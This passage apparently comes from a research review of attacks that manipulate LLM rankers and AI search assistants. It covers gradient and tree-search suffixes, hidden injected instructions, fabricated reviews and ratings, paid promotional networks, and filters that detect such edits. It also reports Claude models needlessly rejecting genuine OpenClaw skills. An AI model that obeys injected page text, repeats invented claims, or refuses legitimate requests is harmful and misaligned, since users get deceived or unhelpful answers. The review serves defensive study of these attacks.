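The effect is largest on the retriever from the source model's own family. The attack worked better when it compared word embeddings from the model's first layer instead of the final embeddings, but this improvement was also mostly specific to the family. The change lowered recall by a further 0.06 on Qwen1.5-7B, compared with 0.01 or less on Jina and EmbeddingGemma.

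Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-Embedding resisted such injections because its developers may have trained it against them. However, CRAFT's sentences lifted 84.6% of targets into the top fifty on the same model, so it does respond to some added text, though perhaps not to tokens chosen on another model.

The method is much less useful for promotion. When the team reversed the search to promote an irrelevant document, recall at 50 rose only from 0.0023 to 0.0060, so the document still almost never appeared in the top 50. They do not expect the reversed method to help a document that is already relevant, because the search only moves documents into or out of a topic. A seller whose coffee machine competes with nine others usually has a document that is already relevant.

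### Between closed models

The newest test of closed models optimises text directly on them, without using an open model as the source. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) searched for edits to saved web pages that would make Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 recommend a chosen business first. An attacker model, which was allowed to invent claims about the business, edited one page. The target model then answered from a fixed set of pages, and the attacker revised its edit up to 20 times.

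The team then tested each successful edit on the other model in five fresh sessions, keeping the pages and their order unchanged. The table shows how often the business came first.

| Request | Edits found on | Number of edits | First on Haiku 4.5 | First on Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan pizza restaurants | Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 100% | 17.5% |
| Vegan pizza restaurants | Sonnet 5 | 6 | 100% | 83.3% |
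| Wildlife tour operators | Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 92% | 22% |
| Wildlife tour operators | Sonnet 5 | 6 | not tested | 46.7% |

Edits found on Sonnet worked every time on Haiku, while those found on Haiku kept only about a fifth of their success on Sonnet. (One test was not run because it would have exceeded Haiku's context window.) Sonnet was also harder to move in the original searches. In the four runs that tried every technique, the search reached first place in 26% of attempts on Sonnet and 61% on Haiku. It is therefore not surprising that edits strong enough to move Sonnet also move Haiku. The same reasoning could explain why text optimised on small open models does badly on GPT-5.1.

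The business never came first in 160 control sessions without edits. Each control gave a model the pages from its own search, so there is no control for Sonnet reading Haiku's pages or Haiku reading Sonnet's. The models also ran with different sampling and reasoning settings, and both come from Anthropic. The asymmetry is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from two requests.

Jin and colleagues report a much better result for text from an open model. Their GCG strings, optimised on Llama-3.1-8B, put about a third of targets first on GPT-4o, and they say the strings transferred well to all four closed models they tested. This is hard to reconcile with the GCG strings in GEO-BENCH, which gained 0.013 on Llama and lost 0.002 on GPT-4o-mini. Some of the difference may come from the starting position, since Jin and colleagues always promoted the last item of ten. But text that only shuffled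 the list at random would put that item first about 10% of the time, so most of the reported success remains unexplained.

### What could explain these results?

**Overfitting to one model's tokens.** A gradient search exploits the exact weights of one network, and other networks have different weights. This fits Brittle-BERT's failure on RankLLM and the strong family effect that Li and colleagues found. But it can't explain why gradient suffixes did so badly in GEO-BENCH on the same weights used to optimise them.

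**Overfitting to a prompt format.** StealthRank lost most of its gain when only the evaluation script changed. RAF's transfer test changed the model while apparently keeping the rest of the evaluation the same, and RAF kept 74% to 102% of its gain on open models. These results suggest that changing the prompt can reduce the gain more than switching to another model of similar size, but they come from different methods, and the script differed in more than its prompt. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) also treats the hidden prompt as a separate obstacle. Its method first infers the victim model's instructions, then builds a substitute model around them.

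A hidden prompt does not explain why the text loses effectiveness on GPT-5.1. If Xing and colleagues used the same prompt there as on the open models, the loss must come from the model.

Xing and colleagues favour the explanation that optimised text transfers when it is natural language, which all models share. A sentence that is likely under Llama is also likely under Mistral, whereas a garbled string may work only on the model it was optimised on. CRAFT's advantage over Brittle-BERT supports this explanation. The GEO-BENCH results don't support it, because RAF's text was far more fluent than StealthRank's but its gains on the other language models were no larger.

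Fluency also can't explain the item's rise, since RAF's text gained nothing when the search optimised only for readability. At most, fluent wording helps an effect transfer to another model. In one printed example, RAF's suffix claims that a fictitious book won the Pulitzer Prize. Any model that favours prize-winning books might rank it higher because of that claim rather than because the text reads naturally.

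Persuasive content may work across language models because they learn from much of the same text, and many may have learned to associate prizes, expert quotations and precise figures with good products. This is the best explanation for why the rewrites raised products' rankings on all four language models in GEO-BENCH without any tuning. It also fits SIREN's finding that when the edit was a claim in the page's visible text, the best result within 20 attempts gave an average normalised gain of 1.00 on Haiku and 0.92 on Sonnet.

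These kinds of rewrite do not raise rankings on every model. In tests by Puerto and colleagues, they lowered the rankings of retail products on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their effect may also depend on the task. Nimase and colleagues cite earlier work in which features such as scientific references had little effect on how language models weighed evidence on contested questions.

**Shared instruction-following.** Developers train most language models to obey instructions, so a command inside an item may work on many of them. Yin and colleagues found that fixed injected instructions succeeded on most of the larger models they tested. This is *generality* rather than strict transfer, because nobody optimised the text on a source model and there is no G(s, s) to compare with. The same applies to rewrites in a fixed style.

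Models also seem to differ more in how they respond to commands than in how they respond to claims about quality. In SIREN's visible-text comparison, commands gained 0.38 on Haiku and 0.04 on Sonnet, a much larger relative difference than for claims. Developers have a clear reason to train models to ignore commands in web pages. It is harder to train them to ignore claims about quality, because a ranker needs the honest ones.

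Prompt overfitting and token overfitting probably both make gradient-optimised suffixes less effective on other models. Rewrites and tree search transfer because models respond to content in similar ways. Neither overfitting nor these similarities fully explain why some closed models' rankings are harder to change.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Existing studies usually change several things at once. A better test would change the model and the prompt separately. Researchers would optimise each text on one model with one prompt, then score it under four conditions: the same model and prompt, a new model with the same prompt, the same model with a new prompt, and a new model with a new prompt. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of scores across these conditions.

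| Explanation | New model, same prompt | Same model, new prompt | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's tokens | Gain falls | Gain mostly remains | A paraphrase loses the gain even on the source model |
| One prompt's format | Gain mostly remains | Gain falls | Optimising over many prompts restores the gain |
| Shared natural language | Fluent text keeps more of its gain than garbled text | No clear prediction | The same claims in garbled wording lose more on new models |
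| Shared taste for persuasion | Gain mostly remains | Gain mostly remains | Replacing the claims with neutral facts removes the gain on every model |
| Shared instruction-following | Gain remains on models that obey text inside items | Gain mostly remains | Turning the command into a claim restores the gain on models that ignore commands |

Every ranker would also have to rank the unedited lists, presented in the same random orders as the edited ones. Otherwise the problem with GPT-5.1 would recur. Tests with a random string and with a neutral sentence, each as long as the optimised text, would show how much any added text changes the ranking.

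Researchers would also need to optimise a text directly on each open victim. Dividing G(s, v) by G(v, v) compares the transferred text with one that the same method optimised on the victim, so a ranker that is hard to move is not mistaken for a failure of transfer. In RAF's test, this ratio is 68% for Mistral, 94% for DeepSeek and 148% for Vicuna. The usual share puts the three models in a different order. For closed models, only methods that work from rankings alone, such as tree search, can be used to measure G(v, v).

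## Do these effects reach deployed search engines and assistants?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put the edited text directly into a ranker's prompt. On a live service, the text passes through several other steps before it reaches the model, and the seller controls none of them.

### From a web page to an answer

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe how an AI search service usually answers a question. The service rewrites the question into search queries, and a web search returns candidate pages. Another component scores the pages for relevance and credibility. The language model then writes an answer from the remaining passages and cites some of them.

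A sentence on the ColdBrew Master's page that raises the machine in a laboratory list may not do so in a deployed assistant. The page must first appear in the results for queries that the seller never sees. The model may then receive only a *snippet*, the short summary under a search result, which may omit the sentence. The operator may also use a hidden prompt to instruct the model how to weigh its sources, or a filter may remove the page. If the assistant searches several times, it may find reviews that contradict the page. Operators can change any of these steps without notice, so a result from one month may not hold in the next.

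Success can also mean different things, because an assistant can retrieve a page without citing it, cite it without naming the product, or name the product without recommending it. A citation therefore doesn't show that the product rose in a ranking.

### Two tests from 2024

Pfrommer and colleagues took the texts that tree search had generated for GPT-4 Turbo and tried them on Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model with web access. They used it as a stand-in for Perplexity's full search tool, which had no API. They put edited copies of the product pages on their own server, under random names so that the addresses gave no hints. They repeated the added text throughout each page in case the service split the pages into chunks. They gave the model the links and asked it to read and compare the pages.

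Across 50 product categories, the target product rose an average of 2.89 places in a list of eight on Sonar, compared with 5.00 on GPT-4 Turbo, so 58% of the gain in places transferred. Some targets had less room to rise on Sonar, because the team had chosen the products that GPT-4 Turbo ranked lowest, and Sonar ranked some of them higher to begin with. The targets covered 54% of the distance to first place on Sonar and 83% on GPT-4 Turbo, so by this measure 65% of the gain transferred.

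This test covered how a closed service processes web pages, which laboratory tests leave out. The researchers supplied the links, so the test did not cover retrieval. They report only individual examples for Perplexity's full search tool.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested Bing Copilot and Perplexity as deployed. They created 50 pages about fictitious cameras, books and news outlets on a domain they owned, and injected instructions into some of them. The pages ranked too low to appear in a normal search, so the researchers' questions named the test site and asked the assistant to compare the site's products with real ones. Few shoppers would ask this way, and the researchers acknowledge that this phrasing may bias the results.

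Without an injection, Copilot recommended the fictitious camera in 34.0% of answers and a real Nikon or Fujifilm camera in 57.9%. With the injection, the fictitious camera's rate rose to 59.4%, while the real camera's rate stayed at 57.9%. Copilot can recommend one camera more often without recommending another less often, because an answer can include several products.

By contrast, when two fictitious cameras competed, Copilot recommended both every time without an injection, so neither could be recommended more often. With the injection, Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend the target as its rival. If it still recommended the target nearly every time, it must have recommended the rival only about 40% of the time.

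One experiment relied more on ordinary retrieval. A research group's website and GitHub page both appeared in the top five results for the group's domain name. The researchers put an instruction on the GitHub page and asked several assistants about the group. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the injected claim that the GitHub page was the most reliable source, and Copilot and Perplexity often failed to cite the main website. Injected text can therefore affect an assistant's answer when the assistant finds the page through a real search, although hardly any other pages compete for a query about one small research group.

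The same method worked on assistants that choose between *plugins*, external tools with written descriptions. A manipulated description made a news plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its rivals. Wildly exaggerated claims had this effect even without an instruction to the model, but ordinary praise did not.

Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections to Bing. The results show that such manipulation worked on commercial services in 2024. The tests involved models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, so the measured rates do not describe those services today.

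### When every seller injects

If an injected instruction helps one seller, its rivals have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues compare the result to a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so than if no one does. The table illustrates this with two sellers and invented numbers. Each cell shows how often an assistant recommends seller A, followed by how often it recommends seller B.

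| | B does not inject | B injects |
|---|---|---|
| A does not inject | 80%, 80% | 30%, 90% |
| A injects | 90%, 30% | 50%, 50% |

Injecting raises A's rate from 80% to 90% if B does not inject, and from 30% to 50% if B does. B also does better by injecting, whatever A does. Both therefore inject and end up at 50%, although both would have had 80% if neither had injected.

Sellers can't all lose in a complete ranking, because the places have a fixed total, but an assistant can recommend both products or neither.

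The researchers tested the idea with four competing listings and injected between zero and four of them. All four did worse when everyone injected than when nobody did. The labels on their chart appear to show how a listing's recommendation rate changes when its owner joins in:

| Rivals already injecting | Bing Copilot | Claude 3 Opus, through Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 1 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
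| 2 | +0.28 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −0.16 | −0.99 |

Nestaas and colleagues conclude that a seller has a reason to inject instructions whatever the others do. If this reading of the chart is right, the numbers only partly support that conclusion. The first seller to inject gains nothing in absolute terms, though it may pull ahead of its rivals. Once three sellers have injected, the fourth does better by not injecting. With Claude 3 Opus the difference is nearly total, because the model often refused to recommend anything after reading several injections.

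So the dilemma depends on how the model responds to injections. If it penalises pages that contain them, as the larger Claude models did in Paeng's earbud test, sellers have no reason to start using them.

### SIREN: real pages without a live search

In SIREN (July 2026), Caville and colleagues tested edits to saved copies of real web pages, with no live search. The pages came from Anthropic's search tool, for four requests about restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza. Because the sources were fixed, a change in rank can be attributed to the edit, but the test doesn't show whether a new search would still return the edited page.

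The team tried 23 techniques on two of the requests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as the targets, then tried eight of the most successful techniques on the other two requests. The chosen business reached first place in 62 of the 124 trials (50%). That rate is somewhat inflated because it includes the trials with techniques already picked for their success. In the trials on the first two requests, which covered all 23 techniques, the rate was 43%.

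A trial counted as a success if any of up to 20 attempts put the business first. Only 10% of trials succeeded on the first attempt. When the researchers replayed the winning edits in new sessions, the business came first 94% of the time on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet. An attacker who could not test drafts against the same model and sources would probably do much worse.

In one run, a false claim raised a business's ranking without an instruction. Sonnet's original answer left out a wildlife tour operator, so the attacker model edited parts of the operator's page that visitors do not normally see. Adding general praise got the operator only an honourable mention. The attacker then invented a specific rating and review count, similar to the figures Sonnet had cited for rivals. The operator rose to second place, and Sonnet attributed the figures to the operator's own marketing. Two attempts later,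 the operator was first, and Sonnet stated the invented rating as fact.

The experiment allowed false claims throughout, so it does not show whether accurate figures of the same kind would have worked as well.

### Current models resist commands better than false evidence

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared commands and false evidence across 13 models. Each model acted as a search agent that could search several times before answering. The researchers used 44 requests for products or services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They saved real Google results and replaced one or three of them with fabricated pages that supported a chosen product. Another language model then judged whether the agent's answer recommended that product.

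Five of the six attacks appear in the table:

- **Hidden instruction:** a command in a part of the page that visitors cannot see.
- **Hidden claim:** a false statement in the same place.
- **Fake authority:** one page that looks like the work of an institution.
- **False consensus:** three pages that seem independent and support the same product.
- **Citation chain:** a fake authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both.

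The sixth attack changed only the snippet and rarely worked. The figures show how often the agent recommended the attacker's product.

| Model | Hidden instruction | Hidden claim | Fake authority | False consensus | Citation chain | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 27% | 30% | 13% |
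| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 5% | 18% | 52% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 18% | 27% | 73% | 66% | 31% |
| Average of 13 models | 0.3% | 2% | 14% | 25% | 37% | 13% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, even on the models that were easiest to mislead with false evidence. On Gemini 3 Flash, a false claim in the same hidden place succeeded eight times as often as a command. In a further test on that model, false consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one fabricated page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Neither extra copies of a single fake authority nor the position of the fabricated pages in the search results made much difference.

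These results measure whether the agent endorsed a product, not where the agent ranked it. They also assume the attacker has already placed pages among the top ten search results, which may be the hardest part of the attack.

A model with a low rate in this table may still accept false evidence on other topics. The researchers also asked agents to recommend *skills*, add-ons that let an AI agent do new tasks, and used false consensus to promote skills that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in 16, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models rely more on their training than on search results, since GPT-5.4-mini searched very little in the main test. This could explain why it failed on skills, a subject too new for its training to cover well.

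Claude's caution made it unhelpful even when no results had been manipulated. It gave no useful answer to any of ten questions about skills for the agent software OpenClaw, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as an option, although both were genuine.

The software around a model also affects how often attacks succeed. Running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw with its default settings raised the success rate of fake authority by 32 percentage points, but the same change lowered it by 11 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Testing a model on its own is therefore a poor guide to the security of a product built on it.

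SIREN found a similar difference between commands and claims. Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised an injected command and named the page that contained it, but neither Claude model consistently identified false claims as manipulation. Models from different developers still vary in how well they resist commands, as Paeng's results for GPT-5.4 showed. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the exact rates will soon be out of date.

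The difference between commands and claims will probably last longer than the rates. A ranker can ignore commands, but it still needs the honest claims and can't identify them from their wording. A model can therefore score perfectly on a prompt injection test and still rank products by invented awards.

Warnings in the prompt help only partly. Chen and colleagues told three models to check their sources, compare them and look for injections. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 31% to 25% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17% to 6% on MiniMax-M2.7.

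### Attempts on live services

Companies have tried to influence live assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that contain hidden instructions. When a user clicks one, the assistant receives instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first in later conversations. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. In June, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that peptide sellers had spammed a biohacking forum on Reddit to influence both services. Both reports document attempts, and Microsoft's count does not measure how many succeeded.

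Bad recommendations do not prove manipulation. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The owners of these sites may have written them for chatbots, or the chatbots may have found ordinary scam sites.

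Some demonstrations show an effect. A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users his made-up claim that he was a champion hot dog eater. But an invented fact that no other page discusses has no competition, unlike a coffee machine, which competes with many others that have their own pages.

Liu and colleagues ran a more systematic test of this kind. They invented a concept that did not yet appear on the web and wrote about it on public platforms, using distinctive names and numbers to make the posts recognisable later. Eight of ten AI search services cited the posts within seven days. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts, and one service cited them within an hour.

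The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. In tests on less unusual topics, one article on a platform that a service already frequently cited had more effect than 20 posts elsewhere. Forty posts on a self-hosted site earned no citations within a week. The standard threat model assumes that sellers edit their own pages, but a new or little-known site may never reach the ranker.

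These results are good evidence of cause and effect because nobody else had written about the invented concept. But the results concern citations and repeated claims, and Liu and colleagues say they did not demonstrate reliable control over rankings or recommendations.

### A paid network and the answers that cite it

Marketing firms also sell such promotion on a much larger scale. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind StealthRank, traced a network that publishes promotional articles on Chinese platforms for paying clients. They started with two articles they had ordered for a fictitious company, then searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients at the same times, and identified 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published about 466,000 promotional articles, many of them ranked lists with the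 client at the top. On Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the median account had nine followers, so the articles are unlikely to have been written for the accounts' own readers.

The researchers then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, the kinds of questions that the articles answer. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 20% if you include every page that names the client, but some of those pages are genuine coverage.

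A second set of questions covered 14 clients with long campaigns. Eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the same category in 68%, but the gap is not statistically significant given the small number of questions. The figures also don't show what the campaigns achieved, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the campaigns. Clients with more articles did not appear more often. Product category made a much larger difference. The assistants named clients in at least 79% of answers in five categories and at most 17% in four.

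Tang and colleagues also found that the client appeared in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it, and in 15% of other answers. This is consistent with the articles influencing answers, but the client's fame could also explain the difference, since a well-known brand would have more pages about it and more mentions in answers. The ChatGPT results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini through an API, rather than from the models most ChatGPT users now have.

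One case comes closer to showing influence. The network's articles describe bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with a client as the king. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three answers and cited pages that contained it. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as the king and said the client's title came from commercial promotion.

China's national broadcaster gave a more direct demonstration in March 2026. Its annual consumer-rights programme showed a paid service that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. For real products, a convincing test would record an assistant's answers before a campaign began and, over the same months, track similar brands that had no campaign. Tang and colleagues began asking their questions in October 2026, after the campaigns had been running for months or years.

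## How visible are the edits, and what do filters leave?

A shop that finds a manipulated description can restore the old text or demote the product, so a seller gains only from edits that get past the shop's checks. Many papers on ranking attacks therefore describe their attack texts as stealthy. Tang and colleagues, for example, call a text stealthy if it is grammatical, fits the description around it and avoids openly promotional phrases.

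### Four meanings of stealth

"Stealthy" can refer to four properties, and a text can have one without the others. The text may read naturally to a person, or contain none of the words on a filter's list. It may have low perplexity, meaning that a language model finds it probable. Or it may go undetected by a *judge*, a second language model that the platform uses to detect manipulation.

Nimase and colleagues show how five methods edit one blender description. StealthRank's suffix is garbled and ends with an instruction to the ranker. RAF's suffix consists of a competing blender's name and a few common words, one of which, "best", is on the keyword list. The single-call method adds a claim that the blades outperform those of other blenders, and its suffix contains no listed word. The tree search method adds a claim that the blender beats two named brands. Its suffix contains a listed word,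 "ultimate", but only in a vague phrase about power and precision, and the claim about the rivals would pass the filter on its own.

GEO-BENCH applies three of the four tests to every edit. Its keyword filter looks for 24 words and 54 phrases. The perplexity ratio is the perplexity of the edited description divided by that of the original. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, looks for material meant to influence a ranking system. The judge's threshold is set to flag 6% of the original descriptions, the same share as the keyword filter flags.

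| Method | Perplexity ratio | Contains a listed word | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG string (30 targets only) | 8.97 | 3% | 100% |
| StealthRank | 4.32 | 54% | 100% |
| RAF | 1.56 | 21% | 55% |
| Tree search, Llama attacker | 0.77 | 44% | 60% |
| Tree search, Qwen attacker | 0.75 | 43% | 22% |
| Statistics | 0.83 | 19% | 74% |
| Authoritative tone | 0.86 | 31% | 10% |
| LLM guidance | 0.36 | 39% | 18% |
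| Content improvement | 0.43 | 74% | 31% |

GCG strings nearly always pass the keyword filter because they contain few real words, but they fail the other two tests. Content improvement produces rewrites that are much more predictable than the original text, so they pass the predictability test, but three-quarters of them contain a listed word and fail the keyword filter. Added statistics rarely trigger the keyword filter but usually trigger the judge. The tree search attacker was instructed to avoid promotional words, but more than two-fifths of its suffixes contained one.

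### What human readers compared

Two of the gradient papers also include human ratings. Tang and colleagues showed participants the StealthRank text and the GCG string for each of three coffee machines, three cameras and three books, unlabelled and in random order. Participants said which text was more fluent, which was more persuasive and which seemed more artificially constructed to manipulate a ranking, or expressed no preference. Across 183 judgements, they strongly preferred StealthRank for fluency and persuasiveness, and found it less manipulative.

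Xing and colleagues asked the same three questions about RAF and StealthRank, and RAF did better on all three. They left out the GCG strings because these were obviously unnatural.

These studies compare one attack with another, and neither includes ordinary product copy. One compares StealthRank's text with a jumble of symbols and word fragments, and the other compares RAF's text with StealthRank's. Readers could prefer RAF's text every time and still find it odd in a real listing, where shoppers see a product's description without a worse version beside it.

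A more useful test would mix edited and unedited descriptions, show them one at a time, and count how many of each kind readers reject. GEO-BENCH has no human study, so it doesn't show how people would judge its tree search texts and rewrites, which gain the most.

### Why perplexity misses fluent text

A perplexity filter flags improbable text, but language models tend to write probable text, so average perplexity usually falls when a model rewrites a terse description or adds a smooth sentence to it. In GEO-BENCH, every black-box method and every effective rewrite has an average ratio of edited to original perplexity below 1. A filter for high perplexity would therefore miss these edits and flag only the gradient suffixes.

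RAF doesn't always stand out either. Its ratio is 0.99 on the RewriteToRank products and 1.20 on STSData. Rewriting with unusual words, which barely affects rank, has a ratio of 1.60 on C-SEO Bench. A single cut-off low enough to flag RAF on STSData would therefore flag many harmless rewrites elsewhere. Computing the ratio also requires the original text, which a platform doesn't have for a new listing.

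A filter that scores a whole description at once can miss a short string among ordinary words. The filter in *SCI-Defense* avoids this by scoring ten tokens at a time and using the worst result. It still caught only 3% of CORE's reasoning texts and 5% of its review texts, because these are fluent throughout. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* tried removing documents with unusually high or low perplexity. Across five language models, the share of answers that used a rewritten document as a source fell only from 50.3% to 50.0%.

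### How much gain gets past the judge

The share of edits that a filter flags is a poor guide to the filter's value, because some edits raise rank much more than others. Suppose four edits have normalised rank gains of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, an average of 0.30, and two filters each flag half of them. The filter that flags the last two leaves a residual gain of (0.6 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, while the one that flags the first two leaves (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.05.

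The table shows the residual gains that Nimase and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is for a filter that flags a text if either the keyword list or the judge does, with the judge's threshold set so that it flags 10% of the originals overall.

| Method | No filter | Judge | Keywords | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| RAF | 0.026 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
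| Tree search, Llama attacker | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen attacker | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Content improvement | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| LLM guidance | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The judge removes all of the gradient methods' gain, which was already small. Tree search with the Qwen attacker keeps 77% of its gain, and content improvement, the best rewrite, keeps 86%.

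For content improvement, the judge tends to flag edits that gained less. Flagging 31% of edits at random would cut the average gain from 0.125 to 0.086, but the judge's flags cut it only to 0.108. The flagged edits had gained about 0.05 on average ((0.125 − 0.108) / 0.31), compared with about 0.16 (0.108 / 0.69) for those that passed. The rewrites moved 22% of targets to first place, and nearly all of these promotions passed the judge.

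The keyword filter cuts the same rewrite's gain to 0.015 but is much less effective against added statistics. Combining the two filters helps, but tree search with the Qwen attacker still gains 0.081, or about 0.7 places in a list of ten.

These figures assume that the platform restores the original text and takes no further action. If it also demotes products whose edits are flagged, a method with a positive residual gain could still leave a product ranked worse on average.

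### Why high separability allows many misses

The judge looks much better when measured by *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen edited description higher than a randomly chosen original, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Its AUROC for content improvement is 0.91, yet it flags only 31% of that method's edits.

An invented example shows how a filter can have a high AUROC and still miss most edits when it must not flag any originals. The judge gives manipulation scores to ten original descriptions: nine score 0.05, and one, written like an advertisement, scores 0.40. Of ten edited descriptions, three score 0.60 and seven score 0.30. The edited text has the higher score in 3 × 10 + 7 × 9 = 93 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.93. But a threshold that spares all the originals must be above 0.40, so it catches only three edits. Lowering the threshold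 to 0.30 catches the other seven but also flags one honest seller in ten.

AUROC counts every correctly ordered pair, including pairs far below any threshold a shop could use. A shop has to choose one threshold, and the share of its flags that are false depends on how rare manipulation is. If ten of 1,000 listings contained tree search suffixes by the Llama attacker, the judge would catch about six of them at GEO-BENCH's threshold. It would also flag about 59 of the 990 honest listings, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false.

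### One threshold, several catalogues

The judge's scores for honest text also vary between catalogues. Nimase and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 5% of the originals in four of their datasets, then applied it to the fifth. When STSData was the fifth, the judge flagged 13 of its 30 originals (43%). When Ragroll was the fifth, it flagged none. STSData is small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a shop would soon have to switch off a filter that flagged even a quarter of its honest listings.

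The judge may miss so many effective rewrites partly because all catalogues share one threshold. It gives Ragroll's original descriptions low scores, so the shared threshold is too lenient there, and content improvement gains the most on Ragroll. A separate threshold for Ragroll might catch more of these edits without flagging more than 6% of its honest descriptions.

Keyword filters have the same problem with different catalogues. GEO-BENCH's keyword list flags none of the original texts in STSData but 20% of those in C-SEO Bench, which includes news and debate articles. Words such as "first", "leading" and "must" are common in news and don't necessarily promote anything.

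### Repeated phrases across listings

All of these filters check one description at a time. Xing and colleagues point out that a platform could also compare many listings, because RAF sometimes adds nearly the same stock phrases to different products. For example, an espresso machine and a cappuccino maker can both get a phrase about a stainless steel body or a user-friendly interface.

To find such repetition, a platform can split every description into overlapping runs of a few words and count how many listings contain each run. It can then look for runs that have suddenly become common or appear in listings for unrelated products. This method doesn't need a language model or a theory of what manipulation looks like.

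Xing and colleagues propose this check but do not test it. Honest sellers also describe stainless steel bodies, so a count alone would flag many of them, especially those who copy a manufacturer's text. Long fixed instructions, such as those that Qian and colleagues tested, should be easier to find because honest sellers have no reason to use them. If only one seller edits one listing, there is no repetition to detect.

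Comparing only the items in one list seems less useful. An early version of the detector in *SCI-Defense* combined a judge's score with a measure of how similar each candidate was to the others. It caught 81% of CORE's reasoning texts and 71% of its review texts. Without the similarity measure, it caught 90% and 96%, with about the same rate of false alarms. Most of the manipulated descriptions were not unusually similar to their rivals, so the measure lowered the combined scores of those descriptions.

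### What order-invariant ranking fixes

A platform can also change the ranker instead of filtering the text. In *Ranked by Position*, published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested several ways to stop attackers from promoting an item by rearranging the list. Telling the model to ignore the order did not help. Across five such prompts, the share of irrelevant films that an attacker could move into the top five stayed between 12% and 13%.

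A more reliable method changes how the model processes the list. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) blocks attention between candidates, so the tokens of one item cannot draw on those of another, and gives every candidate the same position numbers. Each item then receives the same score wherever it appears in the list. Both changes are necessary, since Zhang and colleagues found that blocking attention alone left 7% of films open to promotion, and sharing the position numbers alone left 9%.

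Zhang and colleagues also tried training an ordinary ranker to score items consistently when the list order changes. The model scores the same list in two orders, and training adds a penalty, KL(p₁ ‖ p₂), which grows as the two resulting distributions over the items move apart. The table shows the share of irrelevant targets an attacker could move into the top five with 50 attempts, along with ranking quality on the book data.

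| Ranker | Films | Books | Fashion | nDCG@10, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.0% | 48.0% | 29.7% | 0.618 |
| Trained for consistency | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.7% | 0.552 |
| Order-invariant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.510 |

The order-invariant ranker almost eliminates the attack but ranks books noticeably worse. The loss is smaller for films and fashion.

An order-invariant ranker gives the same texts the same scores in any order, but a seller could still raise a description's score in every order by editing it. Even with unedited texts, 15.7% of the irrelevant films reached the order-invariant ranker's top five because the model misjudged their content.

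Order invariance could make it easier for a seller to manipulate rankings, because lucky orders would no longer distort the scores in a tree search. But blocking attention between candidates should prevent text in one item from changing how the model processes the others. Zhang and colleagues kept all descriptions fixed in their attack tests, so their results don't show which effect would matter more.

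### Defences tested in 2026

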